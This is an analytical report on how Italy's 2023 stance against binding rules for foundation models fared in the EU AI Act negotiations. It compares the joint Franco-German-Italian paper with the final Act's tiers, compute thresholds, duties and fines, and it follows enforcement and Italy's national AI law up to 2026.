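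Civil-society groups urged the Italian government to drop the proposal. On 24 November the Don't Spy EU campaign announced that it had written to Italian officials together with The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights. It asked why Italy would side with two countries that were protecting their own large technology companies, when Italy had many open-source software firms that needed protection instead.

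The question was good, but the point about open source is less convincing, because the European Parliament's rules would have applied to open-source models too and could have burdened some of the firms the NGOs wanted to defend. The groups do not seem to have known who had decided Italy's position either, and they sent their letter to members of the government, members of the Italian parliament and Italy's representatives in Brussels on the grounds that any of them might influence it.

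### Was Italy more flexible than France?

By early December, France, Germany and Italy no longer appeared equally firm. EU ambassadors discussed foundation models on Friday 1 December, and Table.Media reported the following Monday that France still opposed tough rules and wanted "regulated self-regulation". It described other countries as "somewhat more flexible", even though Germany and Italy had supported the French position in the joint paper. This implies, but does not state, that Italy was among the more flexible countries. The Spanish presidency was confident that it could bring all three back behind a common Council mandate.

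Butti's statement at the Telecom Council on 5 December goes much further. According to PRP Channel, a small Italian news site, he told a press agency that Italy wanted simple and certain rules, with sanctions, for every AI model and system, and he explicitly included foundation models. He said codes of conduct could explain the rules "without replacing the rules", and a company that ignored a code would face the sanctions in the law.

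Butti's description is very hard to reconcile with the joint paper, even though the compulsory model card was arguably already a rule for every model. He was talking about penalties that would exist from the start and codes that would help companies follow the law. That is closer to the tiered approach that Italy had helped to block, although he did not mention tiers.

PRP Channel's report warrants caution. It does not name the agency, and its English reads like a machine translation, with "founding" models instead of foundation models. It also suggests that Germany could invoke a "sovereignty clause" to delay a decision, although no single government could veto the law. *Council agrees on key positions in transportation and telecommunications* (Bellucci, 2023) confirms that the ministers discussed the AI Act that day, but does not mention Butti. The quotation is detailed, so the site probably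 understood its main point, but the exact words may not be his.

PRP Channel also ranks the governments differently from Table.Media. It describes Germany as the most intransigent of the three and France as moving toward Italy's position, with Le Maire even suggesting a CE mark, the EU's product-safety label, for AI platforms. Table.Media is the more specialized source, and its account fits better with France later leading the discontent over the final deal, as Briganti (2024) reported in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*. In both accounts, though, Italy was not the main obstacle in December.

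If the quotation is roughly accurate, Italian ministers called for binding rules both before and after their government signed a paper against them. Italy may have changed its mind twice in five weeks, or Urso and Butti may never have been closely involved in the paper. The simplest explanation is that Italy cared more about siding with France and Germany than about the details of self-regulation, and had little reason to hold out once a compromise was possible.

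## How much of Italy's position survived the December 2023 compromise?

Little of Italy's position survived. The final AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of all general-purpose AI models, its name for foundation models, and stricter ones on the developers of the most powerful. The joint paper had opposed both. Model cards and codes survived, but only as ways of complying with the law. The three governments may also have helped remove one strict rule, the outside audits in the Spanish draft of early November.

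### The last two weeks of negotiation

The Commission responded quickly to the joint paper, circulating a compromise on 19 November 2023. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the compromise separated general-purpose AI models from the systems built on them, as the three governments had suggested. All developers would have to keep technical documentation, such as model cards, up to date, and codes of practice would cover at least their transparency measures. The Commission took the ideas of model cards and codes from the joint paper and attached them to legal duties.

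Parliament's negotiators wrote on 24 November that they could accept codes of practice as a supplement to binding transparency rules for every model. They also wanted small companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes. They made no progress at another technical meeting with the Spanish presidency on 27 November. They asked for binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

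Yet the text the presidency sent to the ambassadors a day later went well beyond them. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency proposed that all developers evaluate and document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. They could prove compliance by following a code the Commission had approved, or by other adequate means. The presidency assured the governments that these were "only very limited obligations". Its refusal on 27 November may have been a bargaining position, since it did not yet have a mandate to offer more.

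Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported that the ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December. It is unclear how much of the text on models they accepted, and France was still resisting. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who chaired the Council's side, nevertheless told the telecommunications ministers on 5 December that the governments had aligned their positions and had enough flexibility to negotiate with Parliament, according to Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023). Butti reportedly called that day for sanctions covering every model, but this was too late to shape the mandate. The ministers only heard an update on the AI Act, according to the Italian Senate's *Attività delle istituzioni dell'Unione europea a Dicembre 2023* (2024).

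The trilogue opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December, and by 1pm on Thursday the negotiators had settled the rules on models. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. When talks resumed on Friday, the Council got much of what it wanted on policing and national security, and the negotiators agreed on the whole law shortly before midnight. Parliament and the Council appear to have traded concessions on the two subjects, but Agence Europe doesn't report a trade.

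Parliament won stricter rules for powerful models. Under the presidency's text, a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The deal lowered that threshold to 10^25, a tenth as much computing, and added adversarial testing to the stricter tier. Smaller developers did better than under the presidency's text, because the deal required evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

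### Eight weeks of doubt

Italy held back from supporting the deal for a while. Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) lists Italy, Germany, France and Poland as the large countries that spoke up at a debriefing for governments on 15 December. According to reports cited by LexBlog, France, Germany and Italy might seek changes to the rules on models. Pinsent Masons recounted that, before the final vote, an unnamed EU official told Politico that Italy also wanted changes and that other member states did not share the three governments' views. These reports are brief and don't specify what Italy asked for, but they make it harder to believe that it had fully abandoned the joint paper by 5 December.

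Germany gave way first. On 30 January 2024 its digital minister, Volker Wissing, indicated that Berlin would support the agreement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. France and Italy together had about 28.5% of the EU's population on the 2023 figures. To block the law, they would have needed at least two more countries with over 6.5% of the population between them. The International Bar Association's retrospective reports that some countries discussed reopening the trilogue but decided against it after weighing the drawbacks.

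*EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (Kroet, 2024) reports that all 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, although the result was uncertain until the very end. A source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes. The late resistance therefore seems to have won the three governments very little.

### The Act and the joint paper compared

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose AI models. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

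Under Article 51, the main test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The International Bar Association's analysis criticizes the definitions as close to circular and warns that they give the Commission enough discretion to run an industrial policy. This is a reasonable form of the three governments' complaint about untested rules.

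Under Article 55, developers of these models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with either set of duties. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99, which the International Bar Association's account cites for these fines, covers other breaches of the Act.

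| | Joint paper (November 2023) | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Publish a model card | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | Contents based on industry practice, with examples | Minimum contents set by law |
| Codes | Replace legal duties | Help developers show that they meet legal duties |
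| Supervision | A governance body that "could" check model cards | The AI Office in the Commission, which can demand information and examine models |
| Sanctions | None at first, possible after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Of the joint paper's positions compared here, only the one on documentation survived, and the model card it proposed became the smaller part of a longer legal duty. The paper was stricter than the Act in one respect, because it made no exception for open source.

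### Two models on either side of the threshold

The threshold counts every arithmetic operation in the whole training run. Agence Europe described it as a computing speed, but it is a total, like the distance a car has traveled. A common rule of thumb estimates it as:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

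Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. The first model has 70 billion parameters and the second has 400 billion:

- 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold
- 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25, above it

With this much training data, a model reaches the compromise's threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The presidency's November threshold of 10^26 would have excluded even the larger model, although that model could still have entered the stricter tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

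Under the Act, the first developer must meet the four duties in Article 53, or only those on the copyright policy and the training summary if its model is free and open-source. The second developer must meet all four even if its model is free and open-source. It must also notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, manage its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the joint paper, both developers would have had the same duty, to provide a model card.

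The joint paper and the Act differ most in how they deal with developers that omit or misstate test results. The joint paper did not say that its governance body could demand results a developer had left out of its model card. Under the Act, developers must include evaluation results in their technical documentation. The AI Office can request them, and the Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect information.

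### What the three governments may have won

The codes of practice and the documentation duty are weak evidence of the joint paper's influence. DLA Piper described the codes as a response to the paper, but they were already in the Spanish presidency's October outline. Keeping the documentation duty was hardly a concession to Italy, since every serious draft included one. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models at Stanford University, saw transparency as the main area where Parliament, the Spanish presidency and the three governments all wanted something mandatory.

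The removal of outside audits is a better candidate for a concession to France, Germany and Italy, and a more substantial change, than the borrowed vocabulary of cards and codes. By 28 November, the presidency's new text had dropped the audits and the duty to register in a public database, and it let developers assess their own systemic risks. The presidency wrote that the text took into account "most recent feedback from the delegations", which must have included those three. Other delegations also gave feedback, so this doesn't prove that the three governments had the audits removed, but the timing fits.

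Stanford CRFM had suggested keeping the audits in its own compromise proposal. It also estimated that the basic disclosures would cost developers little, because they already collect most of the information for themselves or their customers. The estimate was informal and left out lawyers' fees, which matter to small firms. If it is roughly right, the joint paper's warning about burdens applied much more to the stricter tier than to the documentation that smaller European developers would have to produce.

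### How Rome presented the result

On 9 December, the day after the deal, Urso and Butti issued a joint statement welcoming it as "a significant step" for AI in the EU and Italy. They added that Italy would repeat its call for "a simple and clear regulatory framework" when the governments came to approve the text. This suggests that they still hoped for changes, but the passages quoted in ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023) mention neither foundation models nor self-regulation.

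Butti was more triumphant after the February vote. He spoke of "the decisive contribution of Italy and the Meloni government" and said Italy had wanted all AI applications, "including cutting-edge generative models", to operate under simple and rigorous rules. In the same article, Briganti reported that Italy had supported France's objections to the rules on those models.

Butti's claim does not hold up for foundation models. The vote was unanimous, and Germany had already broken up the most likely blocking minority, so Italy's approval was not decisive. The Act contains the tiers that Italy had opposed, and it provides for fines, which the joint paper had left undecided. If the joint paper helped to remove the outside audits, it made the rules less rigorous, which is the opposite of what Butti took credit for. Italy may have contributed more to other parts of the law, but Briganti quotes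 no example from Butti.

Butti's stated aim is much closer to what he reportedly said on 5 December than to the joint paper. Alfieri reported in *Butti* that, at an event later in 2024, he said the Act had a vision the Italian government "shares very much" and that some regulation was essential, but complained that Europe was better at regulating than at investing.

### Enforcement and Italy's own law

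The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Commission had published the code of practice, drafted by independent experts. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to keeping up-to-date documentation and giving it to companies that want to build on their models (European Commission, 2025). A second chapter covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

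OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose complaints had helped to start the dispute in 2023, and the Italian companies Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code differs greatly from the one in the joint paper, because developers that don't sign it must still obey the Act. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties.

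By then the EU was revising the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council had already promised to approve the same text, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposta di REGOLAMENTO DEL PARLAMENTO EUROPEO E DEL CONSIGLIO* (2026). The package largely addresses problems with high-risk systems, such as late technical standards. One change also covers developers of AI models, who may exceptionally process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Conservatives and Reformists, the group of Meloni's party, tabled eleven amendments, and none passed. These amendments are weak evidence of what the Italian government wanted, since a parliamentary group does not speak for it.

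Italy also passed its own AI law, Law 132/2025, which entered into force on 10 October 2025. It was the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). The law states that it adds no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, but it has special rules for healthcare, public administration, the courts and work. For example, patients must be told that an AI system is being used and how it reaches its decisions. The Commission worried that such extra rules could fragment the EU market.

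These rules fit the joint paper's principle that the law should regulate uses of AI. Another part of the law goes against that principle by instructing the government to define, by decree, the rights and obligations of organizations that train AI systems, with penalties for breaches. The government had twelve months, until October 2026, to issue the decrees. They were also supposed to settle who is liable for harm and give formal sanctioning powers to the national authorities, the digital agency AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN. The Commission had questioned whether government agencies like these would be independent enough to supervise AI.
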